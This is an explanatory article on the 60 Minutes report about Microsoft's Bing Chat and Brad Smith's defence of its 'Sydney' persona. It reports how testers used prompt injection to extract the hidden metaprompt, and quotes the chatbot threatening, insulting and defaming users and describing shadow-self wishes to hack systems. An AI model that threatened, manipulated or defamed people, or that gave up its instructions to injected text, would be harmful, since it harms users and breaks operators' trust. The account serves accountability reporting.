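# The 60 Minutes report of March 2023 on Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Brad Smith's defence of it

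## The broadcast and the Sydney incidents that led to it

On 5 March 2023 the CBS television news magazine 60 Minutes broadcast a report by Lesley Stahl on AI chatbots. It focused on Bing Chat, which Microsoft had added to its Bing search engine on 7 February, and on Sydney, a hostile, emotional persona that testers had encountered in the chatbot. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke for the company.

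Stahl's team went to Seattle to interview Smith the week before the broadcast, according to CBS News' transcript, *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. Ayesha Siddiqi produced the report, with Kate Morris as associate producer, and Warren Lustig edited it. TheTVDB's episode listing, *Please Let Me Die; Who is Minding the Chatbots?; David Byrne* (2023), places the chatbot story second, between one on Ukrainian prisoners of war describing Russian captivity and an interview with David Byrne.

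TVLine's *Ratings* (2023) gave a preliminary figure of 6.7 million viewers, the most for any programme that night. Nielsen's figures for the week agree with it. Herbert reported in *‘Young Sheldon’ leads CBS to 5th TV ratings win in 6 weeks* that 60 Minutes came third among prime-time programmes. Only the top two passed 7 million and the fifth averaged 6.715 million, so the final figure for 60 Minutes was between 6.715 million and 7 million.

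### How Bing Chat produced a reply

Bing Chat ran on a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next words, which lets it hold a conversation. The model came from OpenAI, Microsoft's partner and the maker of ChatGPT. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), last updated that April, describes how Bing Chat produced its answers.

When a user typed a message, the system searched the web. It then gave the model the message, the recent part of the conversation, the top search results and the metaprompt, Microsoft's word for the hidden instructions that accompanied every conversation. The model generated a reply from these. Microsoft uses the term grounding for supplying search results so that the answer rests on published pages. Separate models called classifiers checked the user's message and the model's reply for harmful text. When a classifier flagged something,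 the system could withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user back to ordinary search.

These steps help explain much of what happened in February. The model received the recent conversation with each new message, so a quarrel or a confession became material for the next reply. It also received search results, so the chatbot could bring up what a user had published about it the week before. A classifier could act on a reply after the model had begun to generate it, which probably explains why several users saw a message appear and then vanish. Microsoft wrote its description after two months of repairs, so it is not a reliable guide to how much of the filtering existed on launch day, though the vanishing messages suggest that some of it did.

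### From the launch to the first restrictions

Microsoft opened Bing Chat on 7 February to a limited number of testers and put everyone else on a waiting list. The first reviews were enthusiastic. Willison (2023) noted in *Bing*, a blog post of 15 February, that people on the waiting list were getting access that week, which may be one reason so many of the strange conversations date from the same few days.

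The name Sydney became public almost at once. On 8 February Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the chatbot to print its metaprompt with a prompt injection, a message worded to make the model set aside its instructions. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old German student and former Tesla intern, did the same the next day and posted a screenshot on Twitter. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* reports that the text he obtained described Sydney as an internal code name, "confidential and permanent", which the chatbot was not to reveal. A Microsoft spokeswoman confirmed to The Verge on 14 February that the rules were genuine. The name was left over from a prototype that Microsoft had tested in India.

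In one of the more comic early exchanges, a user asked where the film Avatar 2 was showing, and the chatbot answered that it had not come out yet because the year was 2022. When the user objected, its replies included a demand for an apology and the line "I have been a good Bing". *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, a Washington Post story published in The Day, cautioned that the newspaper could not independently verify the screenshots.

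Von Hagen went back to the chatbot on 14 February, after joking with friends about what AI systems might think of them. He asked what it knew about him and what its honest opinion of him was. The answer gave correct details from his public profile, praised his talent and curiosity, and then called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". According to BGR, he also asked which mattered more to Bing, protecting its rules from manipulation by him or not harming him, and the reply put the rules first. He published the exchange in two screenshots. The second question was leading, since it set the rules against his safety and asked the model to choose, but the first was about as neutral as a question about oneself can be, and the answer to it was already hostile.

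Von Hagen had a second conversation with the chatbot that is easy to confuse with this one. He told it that he had the hacking skills to shut it down, and NDTV quotes a reply that warned him of "legal consequences". Tech Newsday's *Bing chatbot threatens user* (2023) covered the exchange on 21 February.

The chatbot's threats to Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, were cruder. In a screen recording that Lazar posted and TIME quoted, the chatbot wrote "I can hack you, I can expose you, I can ruin you", among other threats, and then deleted its messages. TIME did not report what Lazar had typed beforehand or how long the conversation had lasted. The recording is good evidence that the model could produce such text and that a filter caught it late, but it offers little evidence of what prompted the threats.

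The case of Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press (AP), is much better documented. He talked to the chatbot on Wednesday 15 February. According to the AP's account, published by NBC DFW as *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, the chatbot complained about earlier news coverage of its mistakes, denied the mistakes and threatened to expose O'Brien for spreading falsehoods. It later compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, mocked his height, face and teeth, and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s. One toxic answer disappeared within seconds and was replaced by a "fun fact" about the full name of a breakfast cereal's mascot.

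O'Brien had asked about the chatbot's past errors and then asked it to explain itself. Allyn's report for the American broadcaster NPR, *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired*, adds that the personal abuse began only after O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should shut the chatbot down. This is consistent with the AP's account if the replies were defensive early and abusive later. The AP calls the conversation long-running but says defensive answers came after "just a handful of questions". Those questions were critical, as a reporter's would be, but none of them, in either account, invited the chatbot to play a villain.

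The longest and by far the best known of these conversations was with Kevin Roose, technology columnist at The New York Times. It lasted about two hours on the evening of Tuesday 14 February, and the newspaper published the full transcript of about 10,000 words that Thursday. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen other people's screenshots and wanted to test the limits of the system. He first asked the chatbot about its capabilities, including which ones it lacked and wished it had. He then introduced the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a person that holds hidden and repressed desires, and asked the chatbot about its own.

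The chatbot answered with a monologue about wanting to be free, powerful and alive. Pringle (2023), in *‘I want to be alive 😈’*, Fortune's account of the transcript, lists the "destructive acts" that followed, among them hacking websites, deleting data and generating false and harmful content. The chatbot then gave its name as Sydney and declared that it loved Roose. When he said he was happily married, it replied, "You're married, but you're not happy." Roose estimated that this took up the last third of the conversation. He tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him a sensible list of things to consider, then went back to talking about love.

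Stahl told Smith on air that Sydney had "expressed a desire to steal nuclear codes". Accounts of the transcript show that this part of the conversation was hypothetical. Roose had asked about the darkest part of the shadow self. According to BigDATAwire (2023), Sydney replied that its shadow self would hack banks and nuclear plants if allowed to do what it wanted, and the text then disappeared from the screen. A second answer, about making a deadly virus and getting people to argue until they killed each other, also disappeared. Roose described the monologue to The Ringer as a list of what the shadow self "would do if it were given the chance".

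Retellings soon left out the condition. Fox News summed up the transcript as "expressing a desire to steal nuclear codes", nearly the words Stahl used, and even Roose, later in the same Ringer interview, spoke of the chatbot's "desires to steal nuclear secrets". Stahl's wording followed this common shorthand, but it presented an answer about an imagined self as a plain wish. This correction applies only to the nuclear remark, because the chatbot declared its love for Roose without being asked, and he could not make it stop. Its insults to O'Brien were not answers to a hypothetical question either.

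Microsoft at first called these conversations rare. Yusuf Mehdi, the company's corporate vice president of search, told NPR that they were "a handful of examples out of many, many thousands" and that there were now a million testers. He conceded that Microsoft "didn't quite predict" this kind of use. On 17 February the company began capping the length of conversations.

### What went on air

Two weeks later, the 60 Minutes report opened with Stahl asking Smith about Sydney. She described the persona as threatening and said that it had frightened her. Smith said his reaction had been "We better fix this right away". He told her, "It's a screen, it's not a person." He said that the chatbot had "jumped the guardrails" after two hours of prompting of a kind Microsoft had not anticipated, and that engineers had fixed the problem within 24 hours. Stahl, who had used Bing Chat before and after the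 change, told him that it was no longer fun. Smith expected the fun to return and compared the company to a driver who slows down for a hazard, adds safety features and then speeds up.

Mehdi then demonstrated Bing. He asked how to officiate at a wedding and received five steps drawn from web pages. When he asked whether a new IKEA loveseat would fit in the back of a 2019 Honda Odyssey, Bing compared the dimensions and said it might not fit with only the third row of seats down. Both answers are examples of grounding. He showed the safety filters by asking how to make a bomb at home. Bing declined and offered a fun fact about penguins, much as it had offered O'Brien the cereal mascot. Mehdi's question contained an obvious danger word, but the conversations with von Hagen and O'Brien had started with questions that no filter would have had reason to stop.

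The report then turned to ChatGPT and outside researchers. Ellie Pavlick, an assistant professor of computer science at Brown University, asked ChatGPT to explain the American government's debt ceiling, and it did so well, comparing the ceiling to a credit card limit. She told Stahl that researchers know a lot about how they build such systems but cannot fully explain the resulting behaviour, which is sometimes better than they expected and sometimes worse. When she asked ChatGPT who Lesley Stahl was, it got Stahl's employer wrong.

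Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, discussed chatbots' false statements, which the field calls hallucinations. He worried less about accidental errors than about people deliberately using chatbots to produce falsehoods. At his request, ChatGPT wrote a convincing news article about a filibuster by a Senator McCarthy against gun control legislation, though neither the filibuster nor the legislation existed. He warned that troll farms could produce such material in enormous amounts. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded an institute for ethical AI, said that drug companies have to run trials and disclose side effects before they sell anything, but that much of what the technology industry builds faces no such requirement.

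None of the three discussed Sydney by name in the broadcast, and their demonstrations used ChatGPT. Viewers therefore heard only Smith's explanation of the February conversations.

In the last part, Stahl asked Smith whether Microsoft had introduced the chatbot too soon, and he said no. He argued that the benefits outweighed the risks, citing the economy, a race with China and the automation of tedious work such as filling out forms. He said it was too early to know which jobs would disappear. Stahl reported that the fun fact about penguins was false and said the inaccuracies were "just constant". Smith replied that accuracy was improving with each day and week. The interview ended with regulation, which Smith called inevitable. He said he would probably support a digital regulatory commission if it was designed well.

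Stahl told viewers in her narration that Bing was using "an upgraded version" of ChatGPT. On 14 March, nine days after the broadcast, Microsoft confirmed that the model was GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same day. CBS had little chance of identifying the model correctly, because Microsoft had said only that it was more powerful than the one behind ChatGPT. In late February, Roose had told listeners that GPT-4 would probably come out later in the year, and the AP had identified Bing's model as GPT-3.5, the one ChatGPT used. According to Microsoft's own document, the company began exploratory work on GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022.

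The description still gave viewers a wrong idea of what they were looking at. The AP reported that ChatGPT was far less likely than Bing Chat to insult people and usually declined or dodged provocative questions. Sydney had appeared in a different product, which combined a model the public had not used before with Microsoft's own instructions and filters.

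## Brad Smith's claim that Sydney was fixed in 24 hours

Smith's defence rested on two details that can be checked, the two hours of prompting and the repair within a day. According to CBS News, he said of the repair that "by the next evening, that was no longer possible". He then asked how often people see problems in life that they can fix in less than a day. On air, Stahl moved on to how the chatbot had changed and did not ask which day he was counting from.

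### Whether the misbehaviour took two hours

The two-hour figure comes from Roose's conversation, which was the best-known case but not a typical one. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post of 15 February on the first week of testing, said the trouble arose in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions". A user can ask 15 questions in far less than two hours.

Fewer than 15 questions could trigger the behaviour. O'Brien needed only a handful, according to NBC DFW, and von Hagen's first question about himself was enough. The behaviour did get worse as the conversation went on, at least in O'Brien's case.

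Long conversations were also more common than Microsoft's executives implied. Mehdi said in NPR's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) that the company had not expected testers to chat for hours about personal matters. But when Microsoft announced its limits in a second post, *The new Bing & Edge*, on 17 February, it said about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. If each of the million testers had held only one conversation, about 10,000 would have been that long. Most of these were presumably harmless, since a long exchange about a holiday, for example, is unlikely to cause an argument.

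Smith's claim that the chatbot had jumped its guardrails is better supported. The vanishing messages are evidence that it had some, though Stahl had suggested that it seemed to have none. Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, told the AP that it was "utterly bizarre that Microsoft decided to remove those guardrails", meaning the filtering that kept ChatGPT's answers clean. But Bing Chat did not run on ChatGPT's model, so it may never have had ChatGPT's protections to remove. Narayanan's stronger objection was that it was "disingenuous" to treat the failures as a matter of tone, because the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others.

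### When the 24 hours began

Taken literally, "the next evening" was Wednesday 15 February, the day after Roose's conversation. Microsoft had not fixed the problem by then. O'Brien had his hostile conversation that day, and in the post it published that night, Microsoft said only that it "may need to add a tool" for clearing a conversation and starting again. On Thursday the company was still considering a limit on conversation length, according to Business Insider, which cited a New York Times report sourced to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. The chatbot's replies were also still defensive on Thursday. When the AP put its findings to the chatbot, it replied that calling it insulting was "unfair and inaccurate".

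Reuters' *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session* (2023) reports that Microsoft announced the limit on Friday 17 February. GeekWire dates Roose's article to Thursday morning, about a day before the limit, which makes the article the starting point that best fits Smith's figure. The limit came about three days after the conversation itself and nearly two days after Microsoft's own post. Roose had told the company about the conversation before he published, so Microsoft did not learn of it from the newspaper.

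Roose's interview with The Ringer, Thompson's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023), could help Smith. Roose recalled that Microsoft first limited conversations to about 11 replies and then to five. If the company quietly introduced the higher limit on Thursday, its engineers acted sooner than the announcement suggests. But Roose was unsure of the number, and he placed both changes after his article came out. At best, Microsoft restricted the chatbot within a day of Roose's article, but it had known about the problem for longer.

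### How the fix worked

In its post of 15 February, Microsoft gave two causes for replies that strayed from its intended tone, a problem it later called conversational drift. A very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model also tended to match the user's tone.

Both causes make sense because the model received the recent conversation again with each message. If a user objected to a wrong answer and the chatbot defended it, the next input contained the objection, the defence and the user's irritated response. The most likely continuation of an argument is more argument, and the chatbot's new reply then added more hostile text to the following input. Meanwhile, the metaprompt stayed the same length and made up a shrinking share of the input, which probably weakened its effect.

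Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, said that when some users tried to provoke the chatbot, it lost track of who had said what and began "predicting what user would say next instead of replying" (quoted in Willison, 2023, *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*). The chatbot could then produce the sort of thing an angry user would write.

The limit interrupted this process. From 17 February, Microsoft stopped each conversation after five turns, each made up of a user message and the chatbot's reply. The user then had to clear the context by clicking a broom icon before starting a new topic. The next conversation began with the metaprompt and nothing from the quarrel. Microsoft did not have to change the model to do this.

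A turn limit could not prevent a bad reply within the first five turns, so Microsoft also restricted what the chatbot would discuss. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reported that Friday's update ruled out discussion of the chatbot itself, and Willison described "aggressive filters" that were triggered when a user encouraged it to discuss its opinions or feelings. O'Brien (2023) found in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I.* that by 22 February it was declining questions about its own rules that it would have answered a week earlier. These refusals would probably have ended the conversations with von Hagen, O'Brien and Roose near the start. Stahl's narration mentioned the limits on questions and length but not the refusals.

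On 24 February, a week after the limit, Parakhin announced a repair aimed at the cause. gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023) covered the repair, a system that labelled the parts of the model's input so that the model could distinguish the user's words from its own earlier replies and from search results. gHacks concluded that the confusion was under control, but the article relied on Parakhin's announcement, which promised "significant" improvements and gave no figures.

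### How Microsoft raised the limit again

Microsoft began to loosen the limit after four days. Its post *The new Bing and Edge*, of 21 February, said that many testers wanted longer chats back and that the company intended to restore them. Three days later Parakhin announced a daily limit of 100 turns, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) reported that on 4 March, the day before the broadcast, he confirmed a limit of eight turns per conversation.

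The number then fell back to six because of what Parakhin called a "regression". Microsoft raised it to ten on 8 March, and Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat's restrictive turn limits* (2023) quotes Mehdi as saying that the engineers' progress was "giving us confidence to expand the testing". The next increase came five days later, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat daily turn limits expand to 150* (2023). Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reports that Microsoft tried out 20 turns over a weekend in late March before confirming them. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reports the increase to 30.

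| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Microsoft |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Neowin |
| By 4 March | 8 | 100 | Neowin |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Digital Trends |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 | Neowin |
| Late March | 20 | 200 | Tech Newsday |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Windows Central |

Microsoft had reported trouble at 15 questions. Its first limit, five turns, was a third of that and left a wide margin, while the limit of eight turns announced the day before the broadcast was just over half. Microsoft raised the limit to 15 on 13 March, 24 days after introducing it, and by June allowed twice that many turns. If the fix had consisted only of keeping conversations short, these increases would have undone it, so Microsoft evidently believed that its other changes had made long conversations safer.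 *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* (Endicott, 2023) mentions the rude replies of February and no new ones, though a short news item about a limit is weak evidence that there were none.

The daily limit mainly restricted total use. It had less to do with drift, because context no longer carried over between conversations. Fifty turns a day allowed ten full-length conversations, as did the 300 turns a day in June. Some users later asked for conversations of 40 or 50 turns for work such as research papers. OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023) reported the company's reply that October.

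Stahl found the restricted chatbot less fun. TechRadar made a similar complaint in *Microsoft's tinkering with ChatGPT-powered Bing is doing more harm than good*, saying that Microsoft had made Bing boring by removing its weirdness. Tech Newsday found that short conversations had also made the chatbot useless for technical tasks such as coding.

Smith's comparison with a driver who slows down and then speeds up again fits the record in the table better than his claim of a 24-hour fix. Microsoft cut the limit sharply, worked on the system and raised the limit in steps. It also gave users a choice of tone, from "Precise" to a chattier "Creative". According to Business Insider, Scott said the company might bring Sydney back as a feature.

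Microsoft may still have been working on hostile replies when Smith's interview aired. In notes dated 3 March, it told testers that it had improved behaviour that made some replies "appear defensive or adversarial". The wording could refer to either leftover hostility or the curt refusals that the February filters had produced.

### The other safeguards

The turn limit was one of several safeguards that Microsoft described in its April 2023 document on the new Bing. Microsoft applied some before the launch, some during each conversation, and some through the way it released the product.

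In late summer 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI began red-team testing GPT-4 without added safeguards. Experts tried to draw out harmful replies to find the model's weaknesses. A second team then put Bing itself through many rounds of red-team testing before the preview opened, and other testers looked for faults without trying to attack it.

Red-team tests find individual failures but do not show how common they are. To measure that, Microsoft's specialists wrote templates for conversations that could lead to harmful content. A conversational program playing a user then held such conversations with Bing. GPT-4 labelled the results using guidelines that Microsoft had adapted from its expert linguists' own, and the company refined these until the model's labels largely agreed with human ones. Microsoft used the labels to score how well Bing avoided harmful content, and could recalculate the score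 whenever it changed the product.

The method suits the problem of drift because it tests whole conversations. However, GPT-4 both wrote Bing's replies and labelled them, so it could miss its own mistakes. Comparing its labels with human ones reduces this risk, but Microsoft gave no scores and did not say whether it was already using the method in February.

During a conversation, Bing relied on the metaprompt, grounding and classifiers. Grounding mainly guarded against false answers, and Microsoft conceded that it did so imperfectly, particularly for calculations, financial figures and precise dates. It offered little protection when a user asked about the chatbot's feelings, because no web page contains the answer.

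Microsoft also counted the phased release as a safeguard. The waiting list limited access while the company watched how people used and misused the product and changed it daily in response. Users had to sign in with a Microsoft account, which made it easier to act against abuse.

In April, the month after Smith told Stahl that the problem was fixed, Microsoft wrote in the document that it had limited the number of turns to mitigate drift and was still evaluating "additional approaches to mitigate this issue".

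### Whether the persona came back

Microsoft later renamed the chatbot Copilot, and in February 2024 users again posted disturbing replies from it. Davalos and Bass (2024) described several in a Bloomberg article, *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*. Copilot told a user who reported having post-traumatic stress disorder that it did not care whether they lived or died. It accused another user of lying and asked them not to contact it again. It gave Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, mixed messages about suicide.

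Microsoft investigated and said users had deliberately tricked the system with prompt injections. It strengthened its filters and said the behaviour was "not something people will experience when using the service as intended". Fraser denied tricking the system and said there had been nothing "particularly sneaky" about his exchange. Other users reported a threatening alter ego, and IBTimes UK's *Users Report Terrifying Responses from Microsoft's Copilot, Raising Alarm Bells* quotes Microsoft's reply that this was "an exploit, not a feature".

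Davalos and Bass wrote only that the replies had echoes of the year before, and these reports do not show that Sydney had survived inside the product. Similar behaviour had returned, however, and Microsoft explained it much as it had in February 2023, when it told testers that most of them would never run into the problem. Fraser's case also shows the weakness of a turn limit, because Copilot began with reassurance and reversed itself within a single reply. Even if Microsoft was right that users had tricked the system, the episode counts against Smith's statement that such behaviour was "no longer possible".

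### Long conversations in later chatbots

Long conversations have remained a problem for chatbots much more capable than Bing Chat. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might at first direct a suicidal user to a hotline but, after many messages, give an answer that went against its safeguards.

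Laban, Hayashi, Zhou and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations for *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (May 2025), comparing how models performed when they received a task all at once or piece by piece. Performance was an average of 39 per cent lower when the instructions came in pieces. The models tended to settle on an answer too early and then build on their own mistakes. The experiments measured the quality of work, not hostility, so they bear more on Microsoft's first cause, confusion, than on its second, tone. The researchers advised users to start a new conversation and restate the task, which is what Microsoft's broom icon had forced people to do.

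*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher, Michala and colleagues, January 2026) is more directly relevant to Sydney. It identifies a pattern in the internal activity of several language models that shows how far a model is from its usual role as a helpful assistant. Models often drifted out of that role when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature, but stayed in it during conversations about coding. The study did not examine Bing Chat, but the finding is consistent with what happened in February 2023. Roose and O'Brien had both asked the chatbot about itself, so Microsoft's ban on that subject may have done as much to suppress Sydney as the turn limit Stahl described to viewers.

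## Whether Bing was released too soon, and Smith's call for regulation

Whether Microsoft released Bing Chat too soon depends more on what the company gained by opening it to the public in February 2023, and on what it could have known by then about the chatbot's behaviour, than on how quickly it made repairs. A company can fix a product within days and still have released it before it was ready, so the quick repair does not show that Smith was right to deny releasing the chatbot too soon.

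### Smith's case for the release

According to CBS News, Smith called Bing a tool that would help people think more critically, be more creative and accomplish more, but said people would also use it in ways Microsoft did not intend. When Stahl said many people would think the risks too big, Smith called the benefits "so great" and AI a possible "economic gamechanger". He also cited the race with China and relief from drudgery at work.

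Most of this is a case for developing AI, and it would have supported a launch in May equally well. Smith did not explain how delaying a search engine by a few months would have helped China. Microsoft's nearer rival was Google. In *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, a Fortune article of 24 February, Mollman (2023) reported that Gary Marcus, who also appeared in the broadcast, had suggested in his newsletter that Microsoft pressed on and forced Google to drop its own caution.

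Microsoft's argument for releasing the product in phases is more relevant to the timing. Mehdi told Axios that February, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," and said the company had to test it with people. Kevin Scott told Roose that his conversation with the chatbot had revealed things "impossible to discover in the lab". On 31 May, CNN's *First Move with Julia Chatterley* (2023) asked Smith whether technology like ChatGPT had come too early. He said it had not, and that companies learn how a technology works by putting it "in the hands of real people".

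The best argument on Microsoft's side is that a company can find faults while they are still easy to fix if it releases a product to a limited number of people and watches closely. Its own testers tend to share its idea of what a search engine is for, while the public will try almost anything. The events of February partly support this argument, since users' long conversations exposed the chatbot's drift and Microsoft changed the product within weeks.

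Microsoft had shown that it could wait, at least when the problem was accuracy. Jordi Ribas, the corporate vice president for Bing and AI, told the Associated Press that the company had received OpenAI's GPT-3.5 technology more than a year earlier and found it too inaccurate for search. *Is Bing too belligerent?*, the Arab News version of the story, reports that Ribas still did not think it good enough in November 2022, when OpenAI used it to launch ChatGPT.

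Critics of this approach think Microsoft should have waited longer. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Mehdi's remark and favours keeping products in the lab until their makers have fully tested them and made them safe. That standard is hard to meet if some faults appear only in public use. But public testing works only if the company notices what users report. Microsoft had already run a public test in India.

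### The complaints from India

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. According to Mollman, Gupta wrote that it "became rude" after being compared with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that this was useless because "no one will listen to you or believe you", and called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed". Gupta then mentioned sharing screenshots, which the chatbot called "a futile and desperate attempt".

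Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The news site Semafor reported that the customer service representative who answered on the forum did not seem to know which product the complaint was about, and asked whether it was "regarding a Bing issue".

Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but the date of the post is strong evidence that they were, because nobody could have copied the style of conversations that became famous three months later. The exchange also resembles the chatbot's later ones with von Hagen and O'Brien. It turned hostile when Gupta challenged it, without two hours of prompting about a shadow self, and the threat to report it made matters worse.

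Parakhin said on Twitter on 19 February 2023 that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year and that there had been "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind. He later conceded that his staff seemed to have overlooked some complaints in the feedback.

The thread became public knowledge over the next few days. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, drew attention to it on 20 February. That evening, Willison (2023) quoted another of the chatbot's replies in *Items tagged bing*, including the line "I am perfect and superior." Marcus wrote about the thread on the 21st, followed by Semafor on the 23rd and Fortune on the 24th. Microsoft told reporters that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", that it had begun testing the feature in India in late 2020, and that it had applied the lessons to the new Bing.

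The 60 Minutes report aired nine days after Fortune's article and did not mention India. Neither Stahl nor Smith raised the complaints on air. CBS had also interviewed Marcus, who had written about them, but the programme included only his comments on false statements and propaganda.

Smith's claim that Microsoft "did not anticipate" this kind of conversation is plausible if he meant how users would behave, since neither article describes anyone in India spending an evening asking a chatbot about its hidden desires. The claim is much less convincing if he meant how the chatbot would behave, because examples of Sydney's belligerence had been on Microsoft's own forum for more than two months before the launch. Microsoft also had the precedent of Tay, the Twitter chatbot it withdrew in 2016, and Scott said Tay had convinced the company that it had to solve such problems.

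The forum posts show that the information had reached Microsoft, but not that anyone responsible for the launch had read it. Parakhin's tweet suggests that he had not, since it would have been foolish to knowingly make a false claim that anyone could check on a public forum. The failure still counts against the argument that companies learn from real users, because one user had described the problem precisely and Microsoft had missed the report.

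Semafor's reporter did not think that companies had to take down every chatbot that misbehaved, but she wanted them to be open about how they had built their systems and what weaknesses those systems had. Microsoft had not at first revealed the Indian tests or what it learned from them, and she called sharing such information "the bare minimum" under the company's own principle of transparency.

### OpenAI's reported warning

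In June 2023, three months after the broadcast, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training. Microsoft went ahead, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* reports that OpenAI was concerned that a model with too little training could give strange replies. A Microsoft spokesperson told TheWrap that the company does not comment on "rumors or speculation".

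If the Journal's report is right, it is more damaging to Smith than the forum thread, because the model's maker would have warned people who could delay the launch of roughly what then happened. But neither summary of the Journal's story names anyone who gave or received the warning, and Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied it.

OpenAI was not especially cautious either. According to Engadget, Microsoft employees were surprised by how quickly it launched ChatGPT. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the company had not told the board before announcing ChatGPT (Fortune, 2024).

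### The Deployment Safety Board dispute

The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that decided when a model was ready. In a document for the British government's 2023 AI safety summit, Microsoft wrote that they had set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on levels of capability above which it would review models "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". Reviews included finding out what a model could do. Microsoft said the companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

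In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, cast doubt on how well this had worked. He had helped organise an open letter in which current and former AI company employees said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. His one specific complaint in The New York Times concerned Bing. He said some OpenAI staff thought Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into the search engine before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found the allegations thin, but acknowledged that the confidentiality agreements might explain why.

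Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, had told the Times that the tests in India did not involve GPT-4, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). The company later confirmed that they did. A letter from Senator Warren and Representative Trahan of Massachusetts to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes both the denial and the reversal. The letter cites a Times article of 4 June 2024 and was public by May 2025, so Microsoft must have changed its account between those dates. Madhyamam wrongly places the change after The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI on 7 April 2026.

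Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022, before OpenAI had released the model, is therefore no longer in dispute. As Madhyamam and the two legislators describe it, the confirmation does not cover the more serious charge that the company lacked the safety board's approval.

Keach Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, made that charge in a 2025 book about OpenAI, and Windows Central also reported that people regarded the test as a major breach. Hagey wrote that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that the joint safety body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. Altman did not tell the directors about the Indian test either, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from the book.

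By Madhyamam's account, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz also reported in their New Yorker investigation that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft proceeded without clearance. Tasha McCauley, another director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said that the breach had been "kind of completely ignored". The advice against the Indian test was separate from the warning in the Journal's 2023 story, which concerned the wider launch of Bing a few months later.

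Farrow and Marantz told WNYC Studios that they had spoken to more than a hundred people close to Altman. Some of their sources are on the record, and Toner has said publicly that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions". But the agreement between the accounts is weaker evidence than it looks, because former directors and their allies probably supplied much of the material for both. Many of them were also explaining why they had tried to dismiss Altman in 2023. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the deployment in India was one of the red flags that led the board to do so.

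Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 went through the board's review is compatible with this, since the review could have taken place after the trial in India and before the February launch. But Microsoft described a process that required a review before a model's first release, and a trial with members of the public is hard to distinguish from a release, at least for the people who used the model.

It remains unclear which model generated the insults to Gupta. Microsoft's tests in India began in late 2020 with models that preceded GPT-4, and the company said in February 2023 that Sydney had run on those. But GPT-4 was in use there at some point in 2022, and the replies on the forum sound very much like the ones it produced in Bing in February 2023, so GPT-4 is a reasonable guess. If an earlier model generated them, Microsoft had even longer to learn that the product could behave this way. According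 to GeekWire, when Mehdi finally named the model on 14 March 2023, he said only that people who had used the preview "in the last five weeks", the period since its launch, had used an early version of GPT-4.

### Drug trials and a regulator for technology

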